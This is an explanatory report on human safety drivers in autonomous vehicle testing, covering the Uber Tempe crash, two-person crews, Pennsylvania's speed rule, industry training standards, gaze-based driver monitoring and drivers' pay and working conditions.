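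It is less certain that a second operator could have saved Herzberg with a last-second warning. Raj Rajkumar, who led autonomous vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab days after the crash that Herzberg might have survived if the driver had seen her even half a second earlier. Data published later suggest this was optimistic. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact. If she had looked up 1.5 seconds before it and taken one second to react, she would still have hit Herzberg at about 32 mph.

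To be useful, a warning had to come much earlier. Suppose a second operator took one second after the car left the curve to notice Herzberg and shout, and the driver then took 1.5 seconds to look up and brake hard. From 44 mph, the car would have stopped about 12 feet short of her. If typing a note had delayed the shout by another quarter of a second, the car would have reached her. With a colleague in the car, the driver would probably have been looking at the road already, which is a more dependable benefit than a warning.

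### Uber's return to two people

*Uber Eager to Restart Autonomous Testing, This Time With Two Safety Drivers* (Willems, 2018) reported in November that Uber had applied to Pennsylvania to resume testing with two people in each car. Uber restarted testing on December 20, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit.

Uber renamed both crew members "mission specialists". The one in the passenger seat still tagged events, but Uber now expected them to monitor the road and the ADS as a backup to the driver. In March its spokesperson had said that keeping the vehicle safe "was not and never has been" that person's role. Uber also trained the two to communicate and limited each person to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, a limit a pair could meet by trading places.

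When Uber added a second operator, the NTSB welcomed it as a first step toward fixing the company's weak oversight. But Uber changed the speed, route, training, software and cabin cameras at the same time, so no one can tell from its later safety record how much the second operator contributed.

### Waymo's sleeping driver

Waymo told Jalopnik that it had used single drivers since 2015, after six years of development and a million miles of driving. It used them only when the hardware and software had been validated, and still required two people for new equipment, new cities and new types of road.

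Uber had also driven about a million miles when it cut its crews to one person, though it had covered them in about a year. Mileage by itself is therefore a poor sign that a car is ready for a lone driver. On one Tempe loop in March 2017, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions, according to company figures CityLab cited. The cars may have improved a great deal by the autumn. A former Tempe operator said an hour or two could pass without a takeover, and that the temptation to look away grew during those stretches.

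Waymo's more careful rule did not prevent a crash. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays a report by the technology news site The Information, which cited two unnamed people. In June 2018, a lone safety driver appeared to doze off about an hour into a drive on the freeway near Waymo's office in Mountain View. His foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the ADS. He did not respond to a bell indicating manual mode or to a second alert, and the minivan hit the median. He was unhurt, no other vehicle was involved, and he later left the company.

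This case supports having a second person more strongly than the Tempe crash does. The driver wasn't breaking a rule that a supervisor could have enforced, and two alarms failed to wake him. The break every two hours that the industry's guide suggests would have come an hour too late. A colleague would probably have noticed his head drop and could have spoken to him before his foot moved.

Waymo responded by putting two safety drivers on night shifts. When an employee asked at a company meeting whether drivers spent too long on the road, they were told that drivers could take breaks whenever they needed. An unnamed safety driver who told Quartz about working 10- to 11-hour shifts alone could also take breaks when needed, but still struggled to stay focused. People who are losing alertness are poor judges of when to stop, so breaks on request are a weak substitute for a second driver.

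Late that year, Waymo moved the staff in its most advanced prototypes back behind the wheel because of safety concerns, according to The Information's *Waymo’s Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and ‘Driver Fatigue’*. For about a year before that, they had generally sat in the passenger or back seat.

### Crews at other companies

After the Tempe crash, Jalopnik contacted all 52 companies with a California testing permit and concluded that two-person crews were the norm. But its article names only a handful of companies, and they were describing their own practices in the week when the use of a lone driver had become a scandal. Claims Journal reported similar practices at Zoox and Argo AI. Later accounts include the Los Angeles Times' *Could the 'Pittsburgh left' help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021), Jin's *A secret weapon for self-driving car startups* (2021), and The Irish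 Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025).

| Company | Date | Staff in the vehicle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | March 2018 | One with validated hardware and software, otherwise two | Jalopnik |
| Toyota | March 2018 | Safety driver and an operator watching the sensor display | Jalopnik |
| Nissan | March 2018 | Safety driver and an engineer in the passenger or rear seat | Jalopnik |
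| Zoox | March 2018 | Two | Claims Journal |
| Argo AI | 2018 and 2021 | Two, both trained test drivers by 2021 | Jalopnik, Los Angeles Times |
| Cruise, Pony.ai | 2021 | Nobody at the wheel; one operator in the passenger seat | Jin |
| Tesla | June 2025 | Nobody at the wheel; one monitor in the passenger seat | The Irish Times |
| Aurora (trucks) | July 2025 | One observer who does not drive | The Irish Times |

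In the later rows, one person sits in the passenger seat. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, told Jin that the operator had a red button to stop the car. That operator is alone, as Vasquez was, but has fewer ways than she did to avoid a collision. A company that uses this arrangement is betting that the car will rarely need help, whereas a company that puts two people in front assumes that it will need help.

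Aurora said its truck did not need the observer to operate safely. The Irish Times noted that driverless trucks become less attractive to investors if the company has to pay someone to sit in each one. Baidu, one of the Chinese developers, launched its robotaxis backed up by remote operators who could take control.

### Pennsylvania's speed rule

Pennsylvania tied crew size to speed. Four months after the Tempe crash, PennDOT's *Automated Vehicle Testing Guidance* (2018), from the state's transportation department, set out these conditions for staffed testing:

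- On roads with a posted limit of 25 mph or less, one safety driver was enough.
- Above 25 mph, the car also had to carry a "secondary safety associate", in the front passenger seat if it had one.
- A company that wanted to use a lone driver above 25 mph had to submit an enhanced driver training plan for the department to review.

In Pennsylvania, the associate had to be a qualified safety driver who had completed the company's training and had easy access to the control that switched off the ADS. Unlike Uber's tagger, who had worked on a laptop, the associate could relieve the driver or end automated driving.

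The speed limit makes sense because a slower car stops in less distance, so a late reaction does less harm. On the road where Herzberg died, a car that brakes hard needs about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph and about 23 feet from 25 mph. The limit does not keep drivers attentive, since they can get just as bored at 25 mph. The training exemption is harder to defend. Classroom training did not prevent crashes on Victor's test track, and a course in emergency maneuvers helps only a driver who has noticed the emergency.

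The guidance was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had obtained permits by November 2019. All six used two operators, including Uber, which didn't need a second one at 25 mph. Arizona, by contrast, imposed no special conditions on a test car with at least one person inside.

Pennsylvania has since rewritten its rules. A 2022 law made PennDOT the state's sole regulator of automated vehicles. PennDOT issued new guidelines for vehicles with a driver in December 2023, and later announced guidelines that let certified companies operate with nobody in the driver's seat. The 2018 crew rule therefore shows how one state reacted to the Tempe crash, but it may no longer apply to companies testing in Pennsylvania in 2026.

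### What a second person adds, and what it costs

A second operator helps only with the failures that the driver misses. In a made-up example, if the driver misses 2 percent of the car's dangerous failures and the second operator catches half of those, the pair misses 1 percent. The second operator will catch a smaller share of the failures the driver missed than of failures in general, because the conditions that made the driver miss them, such as poor light or weeks of flawless driving by the car, also affect the second operator.

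A second person may also make the driver less careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because someone else is there to do it. In the example, the driver's own miss rate would have to double, from 2 to 4 percent, for the pair to do no better than a lone driver. That is a large effect, but it is possible if the driver believes the second operator is watching the road when the operator is mostly looking at a laptop.

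Conversation could help or hurt a safety driver's attention. Kelley described his partners as stimulating during 8- to 10-hour shifts on the same loops, and a phone call helped people keeping watch in Klein and Feltmate's review. But if Greenlee and his colleagues are right that watching overloads people, talking about anything but the road adds to the load. Crews that talk about the road, as Toyota's did, avoid most of this problem.

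Companies drop the second operator anyway because of the cost. Uber paid its Pittsburgh operators $24 an hour, according to Route Fifty. Suppose a second operator cuts the miss rate from 2 percent to 1 percent and the car averages 20 mph. If the car has a dangerous failure every 1,000 miles, the second operator prevents one crash per 100,000 miles, for about $120,000 in wages. At the rate Waymo reported for Phoenix in 2019, one prevented contact per 226,000 miles, the second operator prevents one contact per 22.6 million miles, for about $27 million. Most of those contacts would be minor.

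The estimate is crude, and it makes a lone driver look too safe, because drivers probably miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. If the miss rate is 10 percent instead of 2, the cost for the mature car falls to about $5 million. The difference between the two cars is still large enough to justify a rule like Waymo's, with two people for anything new and one for a proven combination of car, software and streets. Uber's mistake was to remove the second person because the paperwork had become easier, when it should have based the decision on how often the driver still had to intervene.

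### Would a camera do the same job?

Nobody quoted above had compared one-person and two-person crews under the same conditions. Kelley and the other former operator had worked in both arrangements, but Uber had dismissed both over safety violations, one of which Kelley disputes. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, told CityLab that he always has a second person in the car, even on a test track, but he was describing a precaution, not a research result. The NTSB's finding rests on the sound principle that two independent checks are better than one, but it is unclear how independent two people in the same car are.

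Some evidence suggests that two people in a car do not monitor it very independently of each other. In a review that draws heavily on aviation, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that teams, like individuals, are prone to accept an automated aid's output without checking it. In a disputed story, Bloomberg reported that Ford engineers dozed off even though a colleague was there to watch them.

A company could test whether a second person helps. Brad Ideas suggests measuring, on the road or in a simulator, the odds that a safety driver misses an incident. The company could repeat Victor's garbage-bag trial with half of the drivers alone and half in pairs, to see whether a partner speaks up or also trusts the car. It could also use cabin cameras to compare how often lone and paired drivers look away on the same routes.

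Those cameras are the main alternative to a second operator. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It costs less than a second salary and, unlike a human operator, can't get bored or be persuaded not to report a friend. It would almost certainly have detected Vasquez looking away for 26.5 seconds, 23 minutes before the crash.

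However, a camera pointed at the driver does not film the road, so it can replace a colleague who keeps the driver attentive but not one who notices a pedestrian. An eye-tracking alarm would not have gone off for the drivers in Victor's study who hit a garbage bag while looking straight ahead. A partner might have warned them, unless the partner also assumed that the car would steer around it. Alerts also may not wake a driver who has fallen asleep, as the Waymo driver slept through his.

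## How should safety drivers be selected, trained and monitored?

Companies should hire safety drivers with good driving records, train them in stages before they supervise a car in traffic, and monitor them at the wheel for as long as they do the job. Uber's experience suggests that monitoring matters most. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had hiring rules, a three-week course, a phone ban and a camera facing the driver, but its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Standards bodies have since published detailed guidance on all three. The guidance is voluntary, and only a few companies have announced the results of an outside audit.

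### Uber's program before the crash

In Tempe, Uber had 254 vehicle operators, 16 supervisors and 40 test cars. According to the NTSB, applicants had to be at least 21 and have one to three years of driving experience, depending on their age. Uber rejected anyone who, in the previous three years, had more than three minor violations, such as speeding, or any major violation, such as driving on a suspended license. It also rejected anyone with a serious violation, such as drunk or reckless driving, in the previous seven years.

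Vasquez met these limits. She had two speeding citations from the three years before Uber hired her and a nine-year-old citation for driving on a suspended license. Stricter limits might have excluded her, but a driving record reflects how people behave when they have to steer, so a clean one is weak evidence that they can watch a car drive itself for hours.

The course lasted at least three weeks. In the first week, trainees spent three days in a classroom on company policies and two days getting used to the car and driving it manually. In the second, they learned how the ADS worked, what its limits were and how to tag events. They also practiced handling emergencies on a closed course, where motorized dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Those who passed a written test and a driving test then spent a week on the routes in their home city with a mentor, who decided whether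 they were ready.

Uber's course therefore covered the situation that Vasquez faced on Mill Avenue. The NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the ADS as factors in the crash, and more hours on the track would have done little to help a driver who wasn't looking at the road.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Although this was grounds for dismissal, Uber dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine. It found the violations on cabin videos, which managers usually checked only after someone had reported a driver. Uber said that managers also made random checks, but it had kept records only of checks that found a violation, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was.

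Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a recording of her before the crash. On her last drive, she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. A supervisor who checked only ten still images from random moments of that drive would, on average, have seen her looking down in three or four of them, and the chance of seeing it in none is under 2 percent. Nobody knows whether she behaved the same way on earlier shifts.

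Uber also failed to enforce its drug testing policy, which called for tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash. Vasquez never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene on the night of the crash. The company had no fatigue program, allowed up to ten hours of driving, and required a break only after four and a half hours. It gave Vasquez an award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which she could earn without anyone checking whether she watched the road.

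### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its training course still lasted at least three weeks, but it now covered distraction, fatigue and emergency maneuvers. New drivers had to complete 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before driving a test car, even manually. Drivers who stayed on from the old program had to complete at least 30 additional hours. Drivers also had to recertify every year.

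Uber changed its supervision of drivers more than their training. It set a new four-hour limit on time in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two hours, and could now show investigators records of pre-employment and random drug tests. Drivers individually signed the phone policy, which had previously been part of a booklet that nobody signed. Whenever the new camera system chimed, a supervisor watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber called this a coaching tool.

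Before the crash, Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Afterwards, the company moved driver training and operational safety into a department independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. It also allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern.

The new supervision addresses the failure in Tempe much better than the new training does, because a supervisor could learn the same day that a driver had looked away for a long time. The NTSB described what Uber installed but gave no figures on how often the chime sounded or whether drivers looked away less as a result.

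### Four standards for the job

SAE International founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) with Ford, General Motors and Toyota in April 2019, and Uber's self-driving division soon joined. The guide that the AVSC published that November is the most detailed of the free documents. It recommends that companies hire only people who have held a license for at least three years and have had no serious moving violation in the past three. Applicants should also pass a driving assessment, a test for five types of drug and a criminal background check, which should cover at least the past three years and disqualify anyone with a felony in that period. The guide also advises companies to use interviews and questionnaires to select people who expect the car to fail.

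Trainees then go through several stages and have to pass exams before they move on. They first practice ordinary driving and evasive maneuvers. Next they study each sensor's strengths and weaknesses to learn when to distrust the car. On a closed course, instructors make the ADS fail on purpose (fault injection), and the trainee has to take over. The consortium says companies should never inject faults on public roads. In the last stage, an experienced colleague supervises the trainee in increasingly difficult traffic.

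The consortium also wants trainees to practice noticing when their attention drifts. This may help less than the consortium hopes, because urging people to be attentive had no effect in the research that Klein and Feltmate reviewed.

Its advice on hours is loose. It recommends that each company set its own maximum, consistent with US federal rules for comparable work. Those rules allow airline pilots eight or nine hours of flying, truck drivers 11 hours of driving and train crews 12 hours on duty. The company decides which comparison fits, so it could in principle choose the railroad limit. The suggested 15-minute break every two hours is also lenient on employers, since accuracy in Mackworth's experiment fell fastest in the first half hour.

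The first version of J3018, SAE International's own standard for road testing, came out in 2015 and largely ignored safety drivers, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. SAE revised the standard in 2019 and again in December 2020, when it added content from the consortium's guide and upgraded the document from an "information report" to a "recommended practice". The standard advises companies to pair novices with experienced testers, and to let engineers adjust the software during a road test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. It gives no guidance on collecting and keeping data on driver performance.

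Britain's equivalent, PAS 1884, was published on November 30, 2021, according to AI Standards Hub's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021). It applies to people who supervise from inside the vehicle and to those who stand outside and keep it in sight, as they might with a small delivery robot. BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* describes it as guidance on responsibilities, competencies and training. According to BSI, it makes the organization running the trial responsible for maintaining operators' skills through tests and refresher courses.

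The newest standard, J3300/3, which SAE International issued in July 2026, certifies individual drivers rather than company programs. Professional drivers who hold SAE's basic skill certificate can take a further examination in supervising automated cars. Certified examiners conduct it, and an outside administrator, Probitas Authentication, keeps the records. Roelker (2020) reports in *Standardized professional driver certification a reality thanks in part to ATC engineer* that manufacturers train and certify their own test drivers and often don't recognize each other's certificates. The SAE certificate solves this problem because drivers can show it to any employer.

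Roelker reported that the automated-driving examination would focus on the driver's thinking as well as car control. Bernie Duplan, a US Army engineer on the SAE committee, told her that drivers need to understand their own mental state and ability to stay focused. An examiner can test whether candidates know the warning signs and take over cleanly. But candidates know the examiner is watching, and complacency grows while nothing goes wrong, so passing is weak evidence of how they will behave after six months without incident.

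The four documents compare as follows. J3018 overlaps with the consortium's guide more than the table suggests, because SAE incorporated material from it.

| | AVSC guide (2019) | J3018 (2020) | PAS 1884 (2021) | J3300/3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' licensed driving, no recent serious violation, drug test, interviews | Draws on the AVSC guide | Guidance on selection | Candidate must hold SAE's basic certificate |
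| Training | Classroom, closed course, then supervised road driving, with exams | Classroom, simulator, track and road; novices work with experienced testers | Guidance on training | None; it tests skills |
| Hours | Company sets a limit; 15-minute break every two hours | Guidance on workload | Not in BSI's summary | Outside its scope |
| Monitoring | Real-time alerts or regular review of recordings; random drug tests | Guidance on monitoring, but not on keeping performance data | Not in BSI's summary | Outside its scope |
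| Re-evaluation | Periodic tests and refresher training | Debriefing after tests | Skills tests and refreshers | Examination to earn the certificate |
| Who checks | The company; states can ask for a summary | The company | The organization running the trial | Certified examiners |

Only J3300/3 assigns the checking to someone outside the company. That check covers the driver's skill on the day of the exam, but lack of skill was not the problem in Tempe.

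### How driver monitoring works

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) divides the ways of detecting an inattentive driver into three groups. Physiological methods measure the body, such as heart rate. Behavioral methods use a camera to track the head, eyes and blinking, including how much of the time the eyelids are closed. Vehicle-based methods infer the driver's state from how the car moves. They are much less useful for safety drivers, because the car's movements don't reveal a driver's exhaustion while the ADS is steering.

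Most driver-monitoring systems in test cars rely on a camera. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a region, such as the road ahead, a mirror or a tablet. A timer starts when the gaze leaves the road and resets when it returns. If the timer reaches a limit, the system sounds an alert and may then escalate, as Uber's did by sending a report to a supervisor.

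A short limit on looking away from the road triggers alerts when the driver checks a mirror or tags an event, and a long one may trigger them too late. In the Tempe crash, Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before the impact, and at 44 mph the car needed about 70 feet to stop. An alert after three seconds would have left her 1.9 seconds to look up and brake hard. An alert after four would have left 0.9 seconds, which is too short for most people. After five, the car could not have stopped in time even if she had braked instantly. Her lawyers said that Uber let drivers look away for up to five seconds to do required tasks, so a timer set to that allowance could not have prevented the collision on its own.

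A timer that resets whenever the driver looks back at the road also lets the driver look away repeatedly. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, but 16 of those looks lasted less than three seconds, so a three-second limit would have missed them. A better system would also add up the time spent looking away over the past minute or so and react if the driver spent a third of it looking at the console.

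Escalating the response to an inattentive driver is harder in test cars than in cars on sale. Some driver-assistance systems switch off when the driver ignores them, which is a useful penalty for a customer who wants to keep using the feature. In a test car, switching off the ADS would hand control to a person who isn't looking. The safer last step is for the car to slow down and stop where it can, or for a second operator to intervene. A supervisor's report comes too late to help in the emergency, but it can change what happens on the next drive.

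The consortium accepts either real-time warnings or, where a company has none, a periodic review of recordings to see how well drivers watched the road. Only a warning can interrupt a lapse in attention. The consortium also sensibly says the monitoring system should be mature technology, so that a company doesn't test an experimental camera while it is testing the car.

### What a gaze camera misses

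The best evidence that alerts change behavior comes from Victor's test-track study, where alerts ended drivers' long looks away from the road. Some drivers still hit an obstacle they were looking at, so the alerts did not make every driver ready to act.

A camera that measures where the eyes point can't detect that a driver facing the windshield is daydreaming. The 2023 paper on classifying attention tries to address this by combining data about the driver and the vehicle into a single attention score. In tests on real driving data, the score agreed with earlier research on automation complacency. That makes it a plausible measure of attention, but it doesn't show that alerts based on the score would prevent crashes.

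Reviewers can also look for signs of readiness besides gaze. The NTSB noted that Uber's cabin videos could have shown whether drivers kept their hands hovering above the wheel, as the company required. Drivers may be distracted even with their hands in position, but a driver who regularly rests their hands in their lap has probably stopped expecting to take over.

Koopman considers the lack of such measurement the main weakness of J3018. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), he writes that the standard seems to rely on training to make road testing safe, and that companies should also monitor how effective their drivers are. He also recommends that the button and other controls for taking over meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Even an attentive driver can't help if the car doesn't respond when they take over.

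Safety drivers' effectiveness depends on how often they react to a hazard in time, and gaze cameras provide only part of the evidence. Fault injection on a closed course can provide more if the company repeats it with experienced drivers and doesn't tell them when the fault will come. The consortium recommends fault injection in refresher training, mainly for practice. A company that recorded the results could also compare drivers in their first month with drivers in their second year to see whether trust in the automation had slowed their reactions.

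### Who checks the companies

The consortium's guide states on its first page that its use is "entirely voluntary", although AVSC announced when it published the guide that all its members would support it in their safety operations. But some of the largest developers were not yet members. Waymo joined in January 2023, and Zoox and the truck developer Torc joined that November.

Voluntary schemes had already produced patchy results. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety. When the NTSB reported in 2019, 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB found that the 16 assessments varied widely in detail, that NHTSA did not evaluate them, and that its guidance included little on how to train or oversee safety drivers.

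Argo AI, a Pittsburgh developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, went further in 2021 by asking TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, to audit its procedures against J3018 and the consortium's guide. Argo AI (2021) announced that it met both and exceeded them in some respects. Its drivers passed tests for alcohol and ten types of drug before a four-week course that included fault injection. They took a 15-minute break every two hours and recertified every year in a program lasting several days. A dashboard camera tracked their gaze and alerted them.

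The truck developer TuSimple announced a similar audit in April 2023. TÜV SÜD found no departures from the same two documents, according to Fleet News Daily's *Leading Independent Auditor “Greenlights” TuSimple Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Safety Processes* (2023), which described TuSimple as the first US autonomous trucking company to publish such a result. Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora’s High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety* reports that TÜV SÜD audited Aurora against a different consortium guide, on how a company manages safety as a whole. Passing a "safety audit" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone examined a developer's drivers.

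The Argo and TuSimple announcements are good evidence that both companies had suitable procedures, but weaker evidence of what happened in the cars. They come from the companies that paid for the audits, and they cover rules, courses and equipment but not how often drivers looked away.

Critics want governments to make the standards compulsory. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), prepared for a congressional hearing, calls conforming to the industry's own standards "the only viable way to get safety". A witness proposed to the Kansas Legislature (2022) that manufacturers should have to certify that they follow J3018 and have an effective system for managing safety. A contributor to SAE Update (2023), a magazine from the publisher of J3018, suggested that the industry could at least pledge publicly to follow its own standards.

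The strongest practical argument for this is that a state transportation department wouldn't have to write its own driver requirements. Koopman advises departments to require J3018 rather than the consortium's guide, parts of which J3018 has absorbed. Anyone can read the guide for free, but SAE International charges $112 for the 13-page current edition of J3018, so residents who wanted to know what a company had promised would have to buy it.

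A larger problem is that a company can have the right documents and still not watch its drivers. In early 2018, Uber would have failed some of the consortium's later recommendations, including having two people in the car during early testing and requiring three years of driving experience from every applicant. It did, however, have a staged course with exams, a ban on phones, a drug-testing policy and a camera in every car. An auditor who read only the policies could have missed the problem, but asking how many recordings supervisors had reviewed in the past month would have revealed it, because Uber had no such figure.

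## Who employs safety drivers, and what are their working conditions?

Some developers employ their safety drivers directly, as Uber employed Vasquez and Tesla employs its test operators. Others, including Waymo, use a contractor. Published US pay since 2018 has ranged from about $20 to $31 an hour, often for shifts of eight hours or more. In interviews, drivers say that the job is tiring, that they are held responsible for the mistakes of a car they only partly understand, and that the job will disappear if the car becomes good enough. These conditions could plausibly make testing less safe, but the evidence is patchy.

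### How Waymo hires its drivers

Until 2019, Waymo got its safety drivers from staffing agencies, mainly Adecco. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal in January 2020, drivers could stay for two years at most and then had to take a six-month break, a rule meant to protect Waymo from claims that it was their real employer. Many hoped to get a staff job, or "white badge", before their two years ended. Morgan, a driver whom Waymo offered for interview, had started looking for other work as he neared a year in the job. He said Adecco had oversold the chance of a staff job. Adecco replied that it makes clear that the jobs are temporary.

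In the summer of 2019, Waymo replaced the agencies with Transdev, a company that runs buses and streetcars for cities and airports. Transdev sells Waymo test driving as a service and employs the drivers itself, so they can stay indefinitely. Waymo required bidders to hire drivers full-time and to explain how they would develop drivers' careers.

The new contract gave drivers more security but put more legal distance between them and Waymo. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg that technology companies avoid direct employment partly to limit their liability. After a crash, she said, Waymo could argue that it had hired Transdev for its expertise in test driving. Waymo would not say whether liability had influenced its decision to hire Transdev. The expertise argument would help Waymo only if a driver's mistake caused the crash, because Waymo supplies the software.

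Transdev still worked for Waymo in 2026. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, the company manages a San Francisco depot where contractors look after the driverless cars. One contractor described the work anonymously to Reist in *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026).

Bus trials often borrow drivers who already have a permanent job. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) describe in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* how First Bus chose six experienced drivers from one of its depots for a British trial in 2023. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* that eight bus drivers in Linköping, Sweden, spend 60 percent of their working days on automated shuttles and the rest driving ordinary buses or trams. These drivers can return to ordinary bus driving when a trial ends.

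### Pay and hours

| Work | Date | Pay | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Pittsburgh | 2018 | $24 an hour | Shifts of 8 to 10 hours |
| Waymo, through Adecco | 2018–2019 | About $20 an hour to start | Shifts of 10 to 11 hours, according to one driver |
| Tesla test operators | Undated advertisement | $25.25 to $30.60 an hour | 6 to 8 hours of driving a day |
| Tesla, San Francisco | June 2026 | $61,620 a year | Full-time |

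The most recent pay figures come from job advertisements. Tesla offers beginners $25.25 to $27.60 an hour and second-level operators $28.75 to $30.60, plus paid vacation, insurance and stock or cash awards. The 2026 salary, from a listing for Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* job, is about $29.60 an hour for a 40-hour week, though the job site may have estimated it. US consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 2018 and 2026, so Uber's $24 would now be worth at least $30, and on these figures pay has not risen in real terms.

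Tesla runs its test cars around the clock. In Austin, it advertises night shifts that end at 6:30 or 8:30 a.m. and a four-day week of 10.5-hour shifts. On Illinois JobLink, the state's job board, it offers 10 to 15 percent extra pay for afternoons and nights and requires at least one weekend day. Six to eight hours of driving is up to twice what Uber allowed after the Tempe crash.

Tesla also expects its operators to look after passengers. In Fremont, California, the duties Tesla lists include greeting riders, adjusting routes and dealing with riders' concerns, which compete for operators' attention while they supervise the software. Waymo, by contrast, told riders in Phoenix not to talk to the safety driver so that the trip would feel driverless, which left the driver with almost nothing to break the monotony.

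Tesla has also asked its factory and sales staff in California to work extra hours as operators for $25 to $30 an hour, according to Guessing Headlights' *Tesla is Hiring Factory Workers and Sales Staff to Run its Robotaxi*, which relays a Business Insider report.

### Interviews with 26 drivers in China

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the job. Between March and July 2022, the researchers interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies by voice call, for about an hour each. They recruited the drivers through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, and paid each one $30. Two of the drivers were women, and 16 had previously worked for ride-hailing or other gig platforms. The researchers transcribed the interviews and sorted the answers into themes. This method works well for learning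 what drivers experience, but a small sample recruited partly through acquaintances can't show how common each experience is.

Many of the drivers considered the job a step up. One said that it did not pay very well, but that the insurance and housing fund made it much better than driving for the ride-hailing company DiDi.

Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few had noticed their attention fading, and some said their attention increased during a long drive. This contradicts the vigilance experiments. Chu and colleagues suggest that busy city streets and fear for their own safety kept the drivers alert, and that short stints helped, since the drivers rarely went more than an hour without a break. They acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit to lapses.

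Former Waymo drivers gave Bloomberg a different account, saying the hardest part was staying awake through dull, repetitive hours in the Phoenix suburbs. One did jumping jacks during breaks, another listened to podcasts, and one said colleagues had eaten full meals at the wheel. They had already left the job and spoke anonymously, so they had less reason to hide lapses than the drivers in China. They also drove on quieter streets.

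Measurements from Sweden suggest that drivers' own reports don't reliably show how well they watch their surroundings. Ahlström and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on the eight shuttle operators in the first and last hours of a shift. The operators were generally alert enough, but they missed 21 percent of the necessary looks to the left, 38 percent of those to the right and 58 percent of those to the rear. The shuttles travel at only about 8 mph, which may make a missed look seem harmless.

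### Risk, blame and an uncertain future

The Chinese drivers felt that they bore the risk of other people's mistakes. When engineers updated the software, they gave drivers only a rough idea of what had changed. One driver nearly hit an obstacle while testing a fault that an engineer had said was fixed. Chu and colleagues point out that developers did not have to ride along on road tests, which may make them less careful.

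Companies also gave drivers opposite instructions. One driver's employer wanted fewer takeovers so that engineers could see what the car would do, while another's manager told the crew to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Drivers said they ignored such instructions in an emergency. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car might be right.

Under Chinese traffic law, the safety driver was responsible for violations that the car committed on its own. An employer might compensate a driver for a fine, but nobody could restore the points deducted from the driver's license, and a bad record could make it harder to get other driving work. Eight drivers said that their company would punish or dismiss them over an accident. Two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One said that a driver who takes over just before a crash becomes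 involved in causing it, while a driver who doesn't take over has failed to do the job. Some companies reduced the driver's share of the blame if the ADS was driving, unless the driver had been distracted.

Many drivers also expected to lose their jobs to the technology. One wanted the car to improve enough to make the work easier, but not enough to put the driver out of work. A former Waymo driver told Bloomberg it was strange to come in every day to "work to eliminate your own position". The Chinese drivers still enjoyed seeing engineers fix faults they had reported, and were frustrated when nothing happened, even though the threat to their jobs in theory gave them a reason not to help the car improve.

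### Later studies of shuttles and buses

The British bus drivers were much happier. Flower and colleagues interviewed all six near the end of each of the trial's two phases. Most trips had two drivers, who took turns at the wheel and changed every hour or two in the first phase. None reported trouble concentrating, and most thought the two-hour turns could be longer. They believed the developer had improved the bus partly because of problems they had raised. After they gave feedback on crewing, the bus company let them choose whether to work alone or in pairs.

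Automation experts often rode on the bus, so a driver who noticed a fault could tell someone able to fix it. But the trial lasted 12 weeks in total and involved six enthusiastic volunteers, so it is little evidence of how the job feels after a year.

Physical conditions can be poor even on a small trial. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024), a study of a 13-week service, reports that four operators supervised the shuttle from a seat without a backrest, wearing a seat belt that did not suit the position. The button for restarting the shuttle after a stop was awkward to reach. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, interviewed operators who go out to vehicles in the field. These operators described hours of sitting, few restrooms, and long waits interrupted by emergencies they had to handle without immediate backup.

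### Layoffs

In 2020, contract drivers were already complaining of insecurity and felt expendable to the outside companies that employed them, according to a copy of an article from The Verge (techyes, 2020). During that autumn's wildfires in California, they had to either close the car windows and risk catching the coronavirus or open them and breathe smoke. Waymo and Cruise said they protected their staff from both. Cruise had laid off some operational staff during the pandemic, while Waymo said it continued to pay its contract workers to stay at home.

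General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi program in December 2024. There is little public record of what happened to its contract drivers, who would not have been included in Cruise's headcount.

### Campaigns for a human operator

Unions have campaigned for laws that would require a person in every automated vehicle, even after testing ends. These unions mainly represent truckers, bus drivers and ride-hailing drivers rather than safety drivers, and their members fear losing their work to driverless vehicles.

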